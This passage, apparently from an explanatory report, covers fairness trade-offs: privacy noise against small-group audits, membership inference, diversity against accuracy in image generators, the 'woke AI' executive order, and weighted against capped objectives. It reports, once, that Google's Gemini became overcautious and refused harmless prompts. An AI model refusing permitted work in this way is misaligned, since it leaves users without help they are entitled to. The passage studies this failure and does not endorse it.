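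| People in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 141 points |

A group one-tenth the size of another has about three times the sampling error but ten times the privacy noise. An audit that compares 1,000 majority applicants with 100 minority applicants might therefore miss a 20-point gap in approval rates, or report a gap that does not exist.

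This conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no other type of noise can remove it. Removing ten people from a dataset one at a time changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105 each time, or about 2.7 in all. Readers can therefore barely tell from a published result whether a group has ten members or none. The auditor could give the small group a weaker privacy guarantee, but matching the larger group's precision, with noise at 1.4% of a count of 10, would require an ε of 10. One person's presence could then make a result about 22,000 times as likely.

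Collecting more data reduces the problem for groups that are small in the sample but not in the population. At an ε of 0.1, noise falls below 5% of a count once the count reaches 283. Repeated audits make the problem worse because the privacy losses add up. Ten reports on the same people, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 1, which is a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Private training

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, usually by a method called DP-SGD. Training normally consists of many small adjustments, each calculated from a batch of records. DP-SGD limits how much any one record can influence an adjustment and then adds noise. The noise can overwhelm the weaker patterns that a model learns from a small group.

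*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) was one of the early studies to find that DP-SGD can widen gaps in accuracy to the disadvantage of underrepresented groups.

How much performance a model loses when it is made both private and fair depends heavily on the method. Watson reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on US income data, with ε set to 0.1 for the private models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

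| Model | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: gap | Logistic regression: accuracy | Logistic regression: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 84.1% | 13.1 | 83.8% | 15.8 |
| Fair | 79.3% | 5.7 | 77.4% | 1.0 |
| Private | 84.0% | 13.6 | 62.6% | 8.8 |
| Private and fair | 83.0% | 4.8 | 74.9% | 0.3 |

The private and fair neural network lost about one point of accuracy, while the private and fair logistic regression lost nine. The private neural network's fairness gap was only half a point wider than the unadjusted network's, which is well within the variation between runs, although Watson takes the results as evidence that privacy makes models less fair. These figures cover only overall accuracy and one measure of fairness, so they could miss large errors in small groups.

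### Why exact fairness and privacy rule out useful predictions

A lender that insists on perfect fairness faces a stricter limit. Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019) that no learning procedure can satisfy ε-differential privacy, guarantee exactly equal true-positive rates across groups, and be more accurate than making the same decision about everyone.

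By the definition of differential privacy, changing k records can multiply or divide the probability of an output by at most e^(kε), so a positive probability can become very small but never zero. This means that if a private procedure has any chance of producing a particular model from one dataset, it has some chance of producing it from every other dataset of the same size.

Suppose the procedure might produce the rule "approve anyone who earns over £30,000". In one possible dataset, everyone in group A who would repay earns £40,000 and everyone in group B who would repay earns £20,000, so the rule has a true-positive rate of 100% for group A and 0% for group B. A procedure that guarantees exact fairness on every dataset can therefore never produce this rule. A similar dataset exists for any rule that approves some people and refuses others, so the procedure can only approve everybody or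 refuse everybody. If the groups were the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay, either policy would be wrong about half the applicants.

The theorem applies only when fairness must be exact and guaranteed whatever the data turn out to be. It also assumes the strict privacy guarantee defined above, whereas DP-SGD uses a looser version with a small allowance, δ (delta), for results that exceed the usual limit. The theorem does not cover a lender that accepts a small gap, or a small chance of a larger one, though such a lender may still need a lot of data. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, review research in which the effect of privacy noise on fairness shrinks with more data or weaker privacy, but remains significant when datasets are small or unbalanced.

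### Membership inference

A model can also reveal whose records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker gives the model someone's details and examines its prediction. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the person was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients at an addiction clinic, the attacker could infer that the person had been a patient there.

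In a simple attack, the attacker guesses that anyone whose prediction error falls below a threshold was in the training data. Suppose this correctly identifies 70 of 100 people who were in the data and 60 of 100 who were not. The success rate is the average of the two, or 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many similar models, some with the relevant records and some without, and checks which group's confidence is closer to the real model's.

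Making a model fairer could help or hinder the attacker, so the net effect has to be measured. Reweighing, for example, gives some people in a disadvantaged group more influence on the model, which could help the attacker. But it may also help the model learn general patterns about the group, so that it treats people who were in the training data much like similar people who were not.

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) applied five fairness methods to decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. They used one synthetic dataset and six real ones, which ranged from 1,000 credit records to 30,448 bank marketing records and included COMPAS. They divided each dataset into four subgroups by a sensitive attribute and by whether the person had the favourable outcome. They then attacked the models in three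 ways and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Fairness method | How it works | Effect on the success of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Gives some training records more weight | Modest reductions, mostly small |
| Synthetic data | Adds or removes records to balance outcomes | Modest reductions on some datasets |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes features to weaken their link with group | Sometimes increased, sometimes reduced |
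| Exponentiated gradient | Imposes fairness constraints during training | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for the other models |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Adjusts predictions after training | Close to random guessing, but with large and unpredictable losses of accuracy |

Suleymanov and colleagues report that the fairness methods changed overall accuracy by at most 1 to 3 percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups by up to 33. They conclude that fairness and privacy are not inherently in conflict. Their results support this for membership inference, since the same fairness method could reduce exposure to these attacks in one model and increase it in another.

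The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, even after the fairness adjustments. The researchers think this is because one person's influence on what a model learns about a group is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's size. Removing one person from a group of 100 takes away 1% of the evidence about that group, compared with 0.01% for a group of 10,000. This explanation assumes, among other simplifications, that the model learns about each group mostly from its own members. It suggests that collecting more records from small groups would protect them better than most fairness adjustments do, though the people added would also face some risk.

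The researchers also trained models with differential privacy, which usually reduced the attacks' success to about the level of guessing. The effect on accuracy varied widely between groups. On the bank data, in one set of tests, a private random forest was 4.1 points more accurate than the ordinary one for younger customers with the unfavourable outcome, and 1.6 points more accurate for older ones. For customers with the favourable outcome, accuracy fell by 39.7 points among the younger and 35 points among the older. This is probably because favourable outcomes were rarer, and a model trained on noisy information tends to predict the common outcome for everyone. A comparison by age alone would have missed most of the loss of accuracy, because the worst-affected people included members of both age groups.

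Differential privacy often narrowed the gaps in standard fairness measures too, but largely by making predictions worse for everyone, which is another case of levelling down. On the COMPAS data, some people got less accurate predictions without gaining much privacy. The researchers tested a random forest with no fairness adjustment and with each of four adjustments, setting ε at 3 and at 5. Across these ten tests, accuracy for White defendants with the favourable label fell by 28 to 49 points, but the success rate of attacks on them fell to within two points of guessing in only one.

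### Where fairness and privacy support each other

Differential privacy has the same mathematical form as the rule of Dwork and colleagues about similar treatment, under which two people's treatment may differ by no more than the distance between them. If we measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by the largest logarithm of the ratio between them, differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets D and D′,

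difference in outputs ≤ ε × number of records in which D and D′ differ.

"Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) defines fairness as treating similar people similarly. The smaller the distance between two people on a measure of similarity chosen for the task, the closer their chances of each outcome must be. Differential privacy sets the same kind of limit on databases, since two databases that differ in one person's record must have similar chances of producing any given output. Differential privacy compares these chances by their ratio. If fairness is measured the same way, and two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 50% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between about 45% and 55%. Techniques that protect privacy by adding noise can therefore also be used to make decisions fair in this sense.

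But the rule about similar treatment compares loan applicants, while differential privacy compares datasets with and without one person's record. A lender could use differential privacy to choose an income threshold and still approve someone who earns £30,001 and refuse someone who earns £29,999. The rule is also a form of individual fairness, so its similarity to differential privacy doesn't solve the problem of small groups in an audit.

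The method of Ekanayake and colleagues aims to improve group fairness and privacy together. One part of the system, the generator, transforms each person's data. A second part, the discriminator, tries to work out the person's sensitive attribute from the transformed data, and a third, the predictor, predicts the outcome. The generator learns by minimising

α × prediction error + β × failure to fool the discriminator + γ × gap in approval rates,

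where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Ekanayake and colleagues report high standards of fairness and privacy without a significant loss of accuracy.

Privacy here means hiding a sensitive attribute, which fits naturally with demographic parity, as in the method of Zemel and colleagues. But hiding the attribute does not provide differential privacy, so an attacker might still be able to tell whose records were in the training data. Other methods combine differential privacy with group fairness. Ekanayake and colleagues report that two of these, FairDP-SGD and FairPATE, remained competitively accurate at moderate privacy levels, but their accuracy dropped steeply once ε was below 2.

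Hiding the sensitive attribute can also make bias hard to measure again. A lender that received only the transformed data could not check whether it approved both groups equally often. It would have to trust whoever transformed the data, or obtain the sensitive attribute some other way.

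## Diversity and realism in generated images and text

An image generator asked for "a surgeon" invents a person, so there is no outcome to compare the picture with, whereas a lender can eventually compare some of its predictions with what borrowers did. Developers still have to decide who appears in the pictures, and they face the same decision when a chatbot invents a surgeon for a story.

Diversity can mean the variety of a system's outputs or the range of people they show. A hundred pictures of White men in different settings are varied but show a narrow range of people. Realism is how closely an image resembles a photograph, while factual accuracy is how well its content matches historical or statistical fact. A picture of a female pope can look like a photograph and still be historically inaccurate.

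### Three targets for one prompt

Suppose 30% of surgeons are women, and a user asks for 100 images of "a surgeon". The generator could show 100 men, because any one surgeon is more likely to be a man. It could also match the statistics with 70 men and 30 women, or show 50 of each.

| Target | Women in 100 images | Chance that an image matches the sex of a random surgeon | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
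| Likeliest image each time | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Statistics | 30 | 58% | 0.88 |
| Parity | 50 | 50% | 1 |

Evenness here is normalised entropy, which researchers often use to measure how equally a set of images is split between groups. For two groups, where p is the share of one of them, it equals

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when everybody belongs to one group and 1 when the split is equal.

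Always showing a surgeon as a man suits someone who wants one typical picture, and it gives each image the best chance of matching a real surgeon. But a set of 100 such images gives the false impression that no surgeons are women.

If 30% of surgeons are women, showing 30 women in a set of 100 images of surgeons makes the set accurate, which matters for a textbook. It also reproduces the effects of any discrimination that kept women out of surgery, and somebody has to choose which country's statistics to follow and from which year. Most users will see only a few of the images, and someone who asks for four has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of seeing no women.

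Showing 50 women suits a careers website that wants to present surgery as equally open to both sexes. It resembles demographic parity, except that it equalises how often each group appears in pictures rather than how often it receives favourable decisions. But it overstates how many surgeons are women and could hide a real inequality. For race, parity also depends on the choice of categories. An equal split between the seven racial groups that one popular classifier recognises would make 14% of the surgeons shown White, whereas a split between four groups would make 25% White.

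Each target is unbiased by one standard and biased by another. A developer can learn from data about surgeons that the second target is 30, but must decide on other grounds whether to aim for it.

### Variety against realism

Often nobody sets a target for the mix of people in a model's outputs, so the mix depends on the training data and on technical settings that developers chose for other reasons. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) examines how these settings affect realism, the variety of outputs, and consistency (how well an image matches its prompt).

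The most important setting is the guidance scale, λ, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image:

image = λ × (result with the prompt) + (1 − λ) × (result without a prompt).

At λ = 1, the model follows the prompt. At λ = 7.5, the two weights are 7.5 and −6.5, so the model exaggerates whatever distinguishes a picture made with the prompt from one made without it. If a model associates surgeons with men, strong guidance may exaggerate that association. Another setting is filtering, where the system makes several images and keeps those that best match the prompt.

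Astolfi and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on seven models, including four from the family behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. They made ten images for each of 5,000 captions. They scored consistency by having another model answer questions about each image, variety by how much the ten images differed from each other, and realism by how closely each image resembled real photographs for the same caption. They also compared whole sets of generated images with whole sets of photographs. They plotted each combination of model and settings as one point on a graph and drew the Pareto frontier through the best points.

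Realism and consistency mostly rose together, and both conflicted with variety. Newer Stable Diffusion models were more realistic or more consistent than older ones but less varied. Raising the guidance scale above 7.5 usually reduced variety further without making images more realistic, so part of the loss was avoidable.

The conflict between realism and variety depends partly on how researchers measure variety. One of the models compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. When it was given thousands of different pictures, it produced a realistic and varied set, with no visible trade-off. But when it reconstructed the same picture ten times, the results were nearly identical.

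The team also requested images of 27 everyday objects in six world regions, with prompts such as "a car in Africa". There was a trade-off between realism and variety in every region, and it was visibly worse for Africa and West Asia. Differences between regions grew as the settings favoured realism more. The researchers suggest that maximising realism might reinforce stereotypes, which is plausible, though this test covered objects rather than people.

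### A wider range of people at little cost

A less varied set of images will not always show a narrower range of people. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, measured the range of people directly. With the prompt "The face of a nurse", they tested two methods for reducing bias, Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi, along with a newer generator, FLUX. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each and generated 100 images per combination. They measured fairness by evenness and usefulness by an automatic score for how well the image matched the prompt. The last column below converts evenness into the share of images showing the less common sex, presumably men.

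| System and settings | Match with prompt | Evenness between sexes | Less common sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 | about 1% |
| The same model with Fair Diffusion | 0.234 | 0.946 | about 36% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| The same model with DeCoDi, best match | 0.240 | 0.366 | about 7% |
| The same model with DeCoDi, most even | 0.225 | 0.999 | about 48% |
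| FLUX, default | 0.225 | 0 | 0% |
| FLUX, most even | 0.229 | 0.242 | about 4% |

Fair Diffusion improved both scores, so Stable Diffusion 1.5's default settings were not on the frontier. DeCoDi could also beat its default model on both measures, but reaching an almost equal split reduced the match from 0.240 to 0.225.

These gains look less impressive given the quality of the images. Bochernitsan and colleagues found that DeCoDi's images were often distorted or "cartoonish", which the matching score did not reflect. FLUX scored worse but made much more realistic images. A system can therefore appear to avoid a trade-off when it gets worse in a way that nobody measured. The evenness score is also highest for a 50–50 split, so a generator that matched the real share of men in nursing would lose points.

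Zhang, Xie and colleagues, in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, compared more qualities at once. They scored 14 models on ten measures, including realism, style and bias, using 40,200 sets of prompts designed to test the measures in pairs. They sorted the pairs into four types:

- synergy, where most images score well on both measures
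- bottleneck, where at least half score badly on both
- tilt, where a high score on one often comes with a low score on the other
- dispersion, where the two scores have no clear relationship or a negative one

Realism tended to conflict with style and with handling ambiguous prompts. The researchers explain the second conflict by noting that a vague prompt calls for a broad range of possible images, while realism favours a narrow one. When they used their map of conflicts to adjust a model called Sana, its realism score rose from 0.57 to 0.60 and its score for ambiguous prompts rose from 0.58 to 0.62. These results suggest that the two goals can be reconciled, although the researchers call the tension irreconcilable in current designs.

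None of the main conflicts the researchers report is between realism and bias. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, had the best scores for both among the models that work from text alone, and Sana's bias score improved from 0.48 to 0.66 after the adjustment. An AI judge gave all these scores, though the researchers found it largely agreed with human raters on a sample.

### The Gemini episode

Developers can also widen the range of people shown by adding instructions to the user's prompt. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that DALL-E 3 expanded short prompts before generating images. It turned "a group of rich people" into a description that began "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting images showed some diversity of skin tone. Without the words "a group of", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity. Twenty images of "a successful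 person" all showed someone who appeared to be young, White and male.

Baum and Villasenor also warned against maximising diversity everywhere, because realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people typical of each city. Google had just made this mistake with its Gemini chatbot, which gained the ability to draw people in early February 2024. Users soon found that it produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that it often downplayed or ignored White people. Google paused all images of people on 22 February.

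The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably want to see more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people from a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

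Google's explanation implies that its two aims were compatible and that the system failed to identify which one applied. Google has an obvious interest in describing a political controversy as a tuning error, but the explanation fits the Viking images well. It is less useful for the surgeon example, where context does not determine who should appear.

Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, later tested Imagen 3 and eight other generators on 60 prompts. Twenty prompts, such as "CEO", left sex and race open, and the others fixed one of them, such as "pope" or "Maasai person". The researchers calculated

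precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown,

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that should appear.

A set of popes that includes both sexes has a precision of 50% for sex, because only one of the two groups shown is correct. A set of chief executives who are all men has a recall of 50%, because it shows only one of the two groups it should. Imagen 3, Google's newer model, rarely added the wrong groups, which was the error that caused the scandal. But like most of the other models, it showed too narrow a range of people on open prompts, the older error that the tuning was meant to correct. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range and made more inappropriate additions.

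### Whether facts and diversity conflict

If the Gemini images resulted from a failure to account for context, giving a generator the relevant facts should correct them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* with a benchmark called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 cases names a group of people in a historical event, such as the Founding Fathers at the establishment of the United States. A language model proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label which races or sexes took part. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

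The main accuracy score is the share of groups that an image correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose everyone in a historical group was White, and the image shows White, Black and Middle Eastern people. The image is correct on five of the seven racial categories, so it scores 71%. It also shows two groups too many, an excess of 2/7, or 29 points.

Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for images with and without a diversity instruction. They then tried three remedies, in which a language model rewrote the prompt before DALL-E 3 generated the image. The table shows the results for an instruction that anyone could belong to the group, regardless of race or sex.

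| Prompt | Race: accuracy | Race: excess groups | Sex: accuracy | Sex: excess groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0 points | 78.4% | 5.2 points |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0 points | 69.7% | 21.1 points |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 23.5 points | 71.8% | 22.6 points |
| Plus facts recalled by the language model | 60.9% | 26.3 points | 78.1% | 10.4 points |
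| Plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4 points | 79.3% | 0.9 points |

The diversity instruction reduced accuracy by almost nine points for both race and sex. Retrieving facts first made the images slightly more accurate than they had been without the instruction. So for historical scenes, most of the conflict between diversity and accuracy came from applying the same instruction to every prompt.

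Reasoning alone was less effective because the language model could identify the relevant facts and still give priority to the diversity instruction. When asked to depict the negotiators of the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, it identified them all as men but planned to include a woman because the instruction asked for diverse genders. Better information can't determine whether accuracy or diversity should come first, so Wan and colleagues made that choice themselves by telling the model to work out who had actually taken part.

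Even the best result for race was under 70%, and images made without any diversity instruction already showed, on average, more than one racial group too many. Part of this may be measurement error. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, tested the classifier that DoFaiR uses to label faces and found that it mislabelled race for about 20% of generated faces and sex for about 2%. If each face independently has a 20% chance of a wrong race label, the classifier will label at least one person as another race in 67% of images that show five White people.

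DoFaiR also contains only historical groups, so it cannot test whether retrieving facts preserves a wide range of people when the facts don't restrict who can appear. Friedrich and colleagues tested prompts with and without such restrictions. They had a language model decide which traits each prompt left open, then write suitable traits into the prompt. This improved both precision and recall for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which suggests that a generator can show a wide range of chief executives without depicting popes as women.

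Someone still has to decide which prompts are open. The researchers class "suffragette", one of the 60 prompts, as having a fixed race, although Sophia Duleep Singh, a prominent British suffragette, was the daughter of an Indian maharaja. They acknowledge that their categories are simplifications and that others would be equally valid.

### The proof in Fact-or-Fair

Huang and colleagues prove that factual accuracy and fairness conflict, which is a more pessimistic conclusion than these experiments suggest. In their proof, a model answers a question such as "Which group has the highest life expectancy?" many times, choosing from k possible groups. Accuracy, a, is the share of answers that name the right group. Fairness is how evenly the answers are spread across all k groups.

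If a share a of the answers names the right group, the remaining 1 − a must name the other k − 1 groups. The answers are most even when those groups share the remainder equally, so each gets (1 − a)/(k − 1). The greatest possible evenness is therefore

−a logₖ a − (1 − a) logₖ[(1 − a)/(k − 1)].

With four groups, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and can have an evenness of 1. The maximum evenness falls to 0.68 at 70% accuracy, 0.31 at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

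The proof is correct, but it has little moral significance for factual questions, because a model that gives the same correct answer about life expectancy every time is unfair to nobody. The proof also doesn't help with the surgeon example. If we counted "man" as the right answer for every picture, the three targets would have accuracies of 100%, 70% and 50%, and evenness scores of 0, 0.88 and 1. All three lie exactly on the limit, as does every other mix of two groups, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

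The researchers' full fairness score adds a second component. It is highest when a model gives the same mix of answers to "Which group has the highest rate?" and "Which has the lowest?". If E is evenness and K is this similarity, then

fairness = E + K − E × K.

A model that always answers "men" has E = 0 and K = 1, so it gets a perfect fairness score. The proof covers only E, but K also conflicts with accuracy, because a model that answers both questions the same way can be right at most half the time.

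Huang and colleagues tested accuracy and fairness with different questions, so no single answer had to be both accurate and even across groups. They measured accuracy with factual questions about 19 US statistics, such as income and obesity. They measured fairness with everyday scenarios, such as a teacher guessing which of four children will do well enough to enter university. In these scenarios they wanted the model to choose at random, because a statistic about a group should not decide how someone treats an individual. The scores below average the results for race and sex.

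| Model | Accuracy on factual questions | Fairness in everyday scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 69.4 | 97.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 72.0 | 97.9 |
| WizardLM-2 | 70.6 | 98.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72.0 | 97.6 |
| Midjourney (images) | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | 44.4 | 90.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (images) | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| FLUX 1.1 (images) | 36.3 | 61.0 |

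The language models did fairly well on both accuracy and fairness, because they treated the two kinds of question differently. Three of the four image generators were no more accurate than random guessing, which would score 37.5. They were not especially fair either, so they were well inside the frontier, and a better model could improve on both measures. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may already have done so.

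A model can stereotype often and still get a high fairness score. When given the relevant statistic before a scenario, GPT-4o picked the racial group with the highest rate 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its fairness score for race in these scenarios was still 89.

The ideal of random choice is itself a moral judgement. If we know only which groups two people belong to, and one group has a higher life expectancy, the person from that group is more likely to live longer. Huang and colleagues can reasonably object that treating people this way fails to respect them as individuals, but that does not make the inference factually wrong. A model could also decline to choose, which in the teacher's case seems better than picking a child at random.

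### Who sets the balance

Companies have mostly set the balance between diversity and realism themselves, sometimes through instructions that users never see. Users can override a default by asking for what they want, and Baum and Villasenor found that adding "diverse and representative" to a prompt widened the range of people shown. But users who don't specify still get the developer's default.

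The US government has tried to influence that choice as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that agencies should buy only models that follow two principles: "truth-seeking", which includes prioritising historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality". The Federal Register's text of the order criticises a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of White people but made them for other races. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models, but must not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

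According to the summary of the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. The order allows for technical limitations and makes exceptions for national security systems.

That December, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued guidance on implementing the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) presents the order's aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies must measure political bias in their models and disclose it. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law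 firm Crowell & Moring, notes that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and that the guidance exempts models a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

Some critics say the policy is too strong, and others say it is too weak. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies must match the government's definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality to win contracts. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts existing contracts under little scrutiny.

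The principles are clear about popes and Vikings, and they lead to the same answer that Google gave. It is much less clear how they apply to the surgeon. A developer who aims for 50 women might be encoding an ideological judgement, but so might one who decides that pictures should reflect the current workforce. A model that shows no women because of its training data and guidance scale may comply most easily, because nobody intended that result, even though it depicts the profession least accurately of the three. A company that has to measure its own bias must first choose what an unbiased set of answers would look like.

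## Combining several values in one objective

On the view that bias is a single optimisation problem, values such as accuracy, fairness and privacy can be optimised together even when they conflict, because one function can combine them all. Raising one value may lower another, but some option will still have the best overall score.

### The case for one formula

Anyone who chooses between models trades one value against another, even if they never assign explicit weights. Suppose a lender could use a model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point gap in approval rates between groups, or one with 82% accuracy and a 2-point gap. If it uses the more accurate model, it has chosen eight points of accuracy over an 18-point reduction in that gap.

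A stated weight also makes decisions more consistent. A bank's Leeds branch might give up £400 to narrow its approval gap by one point, while its London branch refuses to give up £100 for the same reduction. If Leeds let its gap widen by a point and London narrowed its own by a point, the bank would have the same total gap and £300 more. A common price per point prevents this waste, provided that a point matters equally in both places.

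Optimising an objective that combines several values is usually computationally feasible. Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018), in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, proved that optimising almost any smooth function of a few groups' results is not much harder than optimising the average result. The function does need some structure, because Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for completely arbitrary functions, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

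The utility function can include social aims as well as accuracy. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to count equal opportunity as a utility. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) similarly suggests adding a preference for diversity to the utility function instead of restricting which policies can be chosen.

### Penalty weights and caps

The usual formula is a weighted sum, such as "profit − λ × gap". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to fairness in deep learning, and cites a method that gives each of three objectives a weight of one third. The effect of the weights, even equal ones, depends on the units. If a lender subtracts the gap from accuracy and records both as fractions, the two models above score 0.70 and 0.80. If it records accuracy as a percentage and the gap as a fraction, they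 score 89.8 and 81.98, which reverses their ranking.

The lender could instead cap the gap and maximise profit within that limit. As with the limit that Zafar's team used, a cap often has a matching penalty weight. It equals the profit that the lender would lose per point by tightening the cap slightly. Suppose the most it can earn with a gap of g percentage points is

50,000 − 25(20 − g)² pounds.

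Narrowing the gap costs little at first and more with each further point. At a gap of g, the cost is 50(20 − g) pounds per point, so a lender with penalty weight λ will stop where 50(20 − g) = λ.

| Cap on the gap | Profit | Matching penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | £49,375 | £250 per point |
| 10 points | £47,500 | £500 per point |
| 5 points | £44,375 | £750 per point |

Mathematicians call the matching weight a Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this weight leads to the same solution as the cap when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the frontier has no dents. But developers rarely know the right weight in advance. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, it took seven full training runs to find a suitable weight for training a neural network to use only half of its parameters. A method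 that adjusts the weight during training can reach the same target in one run.

### A model that no weight selects

Weighting two values and capping one of them can lead to different choices when part of the trade-off frontier curves inward. Suppose a lender has three models and scores each by accuracy − λ × gap.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Score if λ = 0.2 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.75 |
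|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.816 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| R | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.805 |

Neither P nor R dominates Q, because P has a wider gap and R is less accurate. Yet no weight selects Q, because it beats R only when λ is below 0.2 and beats P only when λ is above 0.75. As λ rises, the lender's choice switches directly from P to R at about 0.44 (0.08 ÷ 0.18). A cap of 0.15 on the gap does select Q, since the cap excludes P, and Q is more accurate than R.

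On a graph of accuracy against the gap, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At Q's gap of 0.12, the line is at an accuracy of 0.864 and Q is at 0.84. Weighted sums miss Q because, as Wei (2020) explains in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, they find only points on the convex hull, the outline that a tight string would make around the frontier. The dent where the frontier falls inside this outline can be very large. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the frontier is a quarter circle that curves inward. Every weight except one selects one of its two ends, and at the remaining weight the ends tie.

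Caps do not have this limitation. According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), each option on the frontier has a set of caps that selects it, and the option's own scores can serve as those caps. But a cap can be too lenient. If another model matched Q's accuracy with a gap of 0.14, a cap of 0.15 would not distinguish between them.

This example is consistent with the one-formula reading, because a formula need not be a weighted sum. The weighted Tchebycheff method scores each model by its largest weighted shortfall from the best available values, here an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.02. Q falls short by 0.06 on accuracy and 0.10 on the gap. If the lender gives accuracy shortfalls double weight, Q's largest shortfall is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for P and 0.16 for R, so the method selects Q. *Double Fairness Policy Learning*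 (2026) uses a version of this method because it can find the whole frontier, including its dents.

### Deciding loans by lot

The lender could do better than Q by tossing a fair coin for each applicant and using P for heads and R for tails. Its expected accuracy would be (0.90 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.86. If both models favour the same group, the expected gap would be (0.20 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.11, so the coin toss beats Q on both measures. If they favour different groups, the gaps partly cancel, and the expected gap is 0.09.

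*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a general method on this kind of averaging. The method works for demographic parity and equalised odds but not for predictive parity, which depends on who gets approved. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) shows that the best randomised fair classifiers are generally more accurate than the best ones without randomisation.

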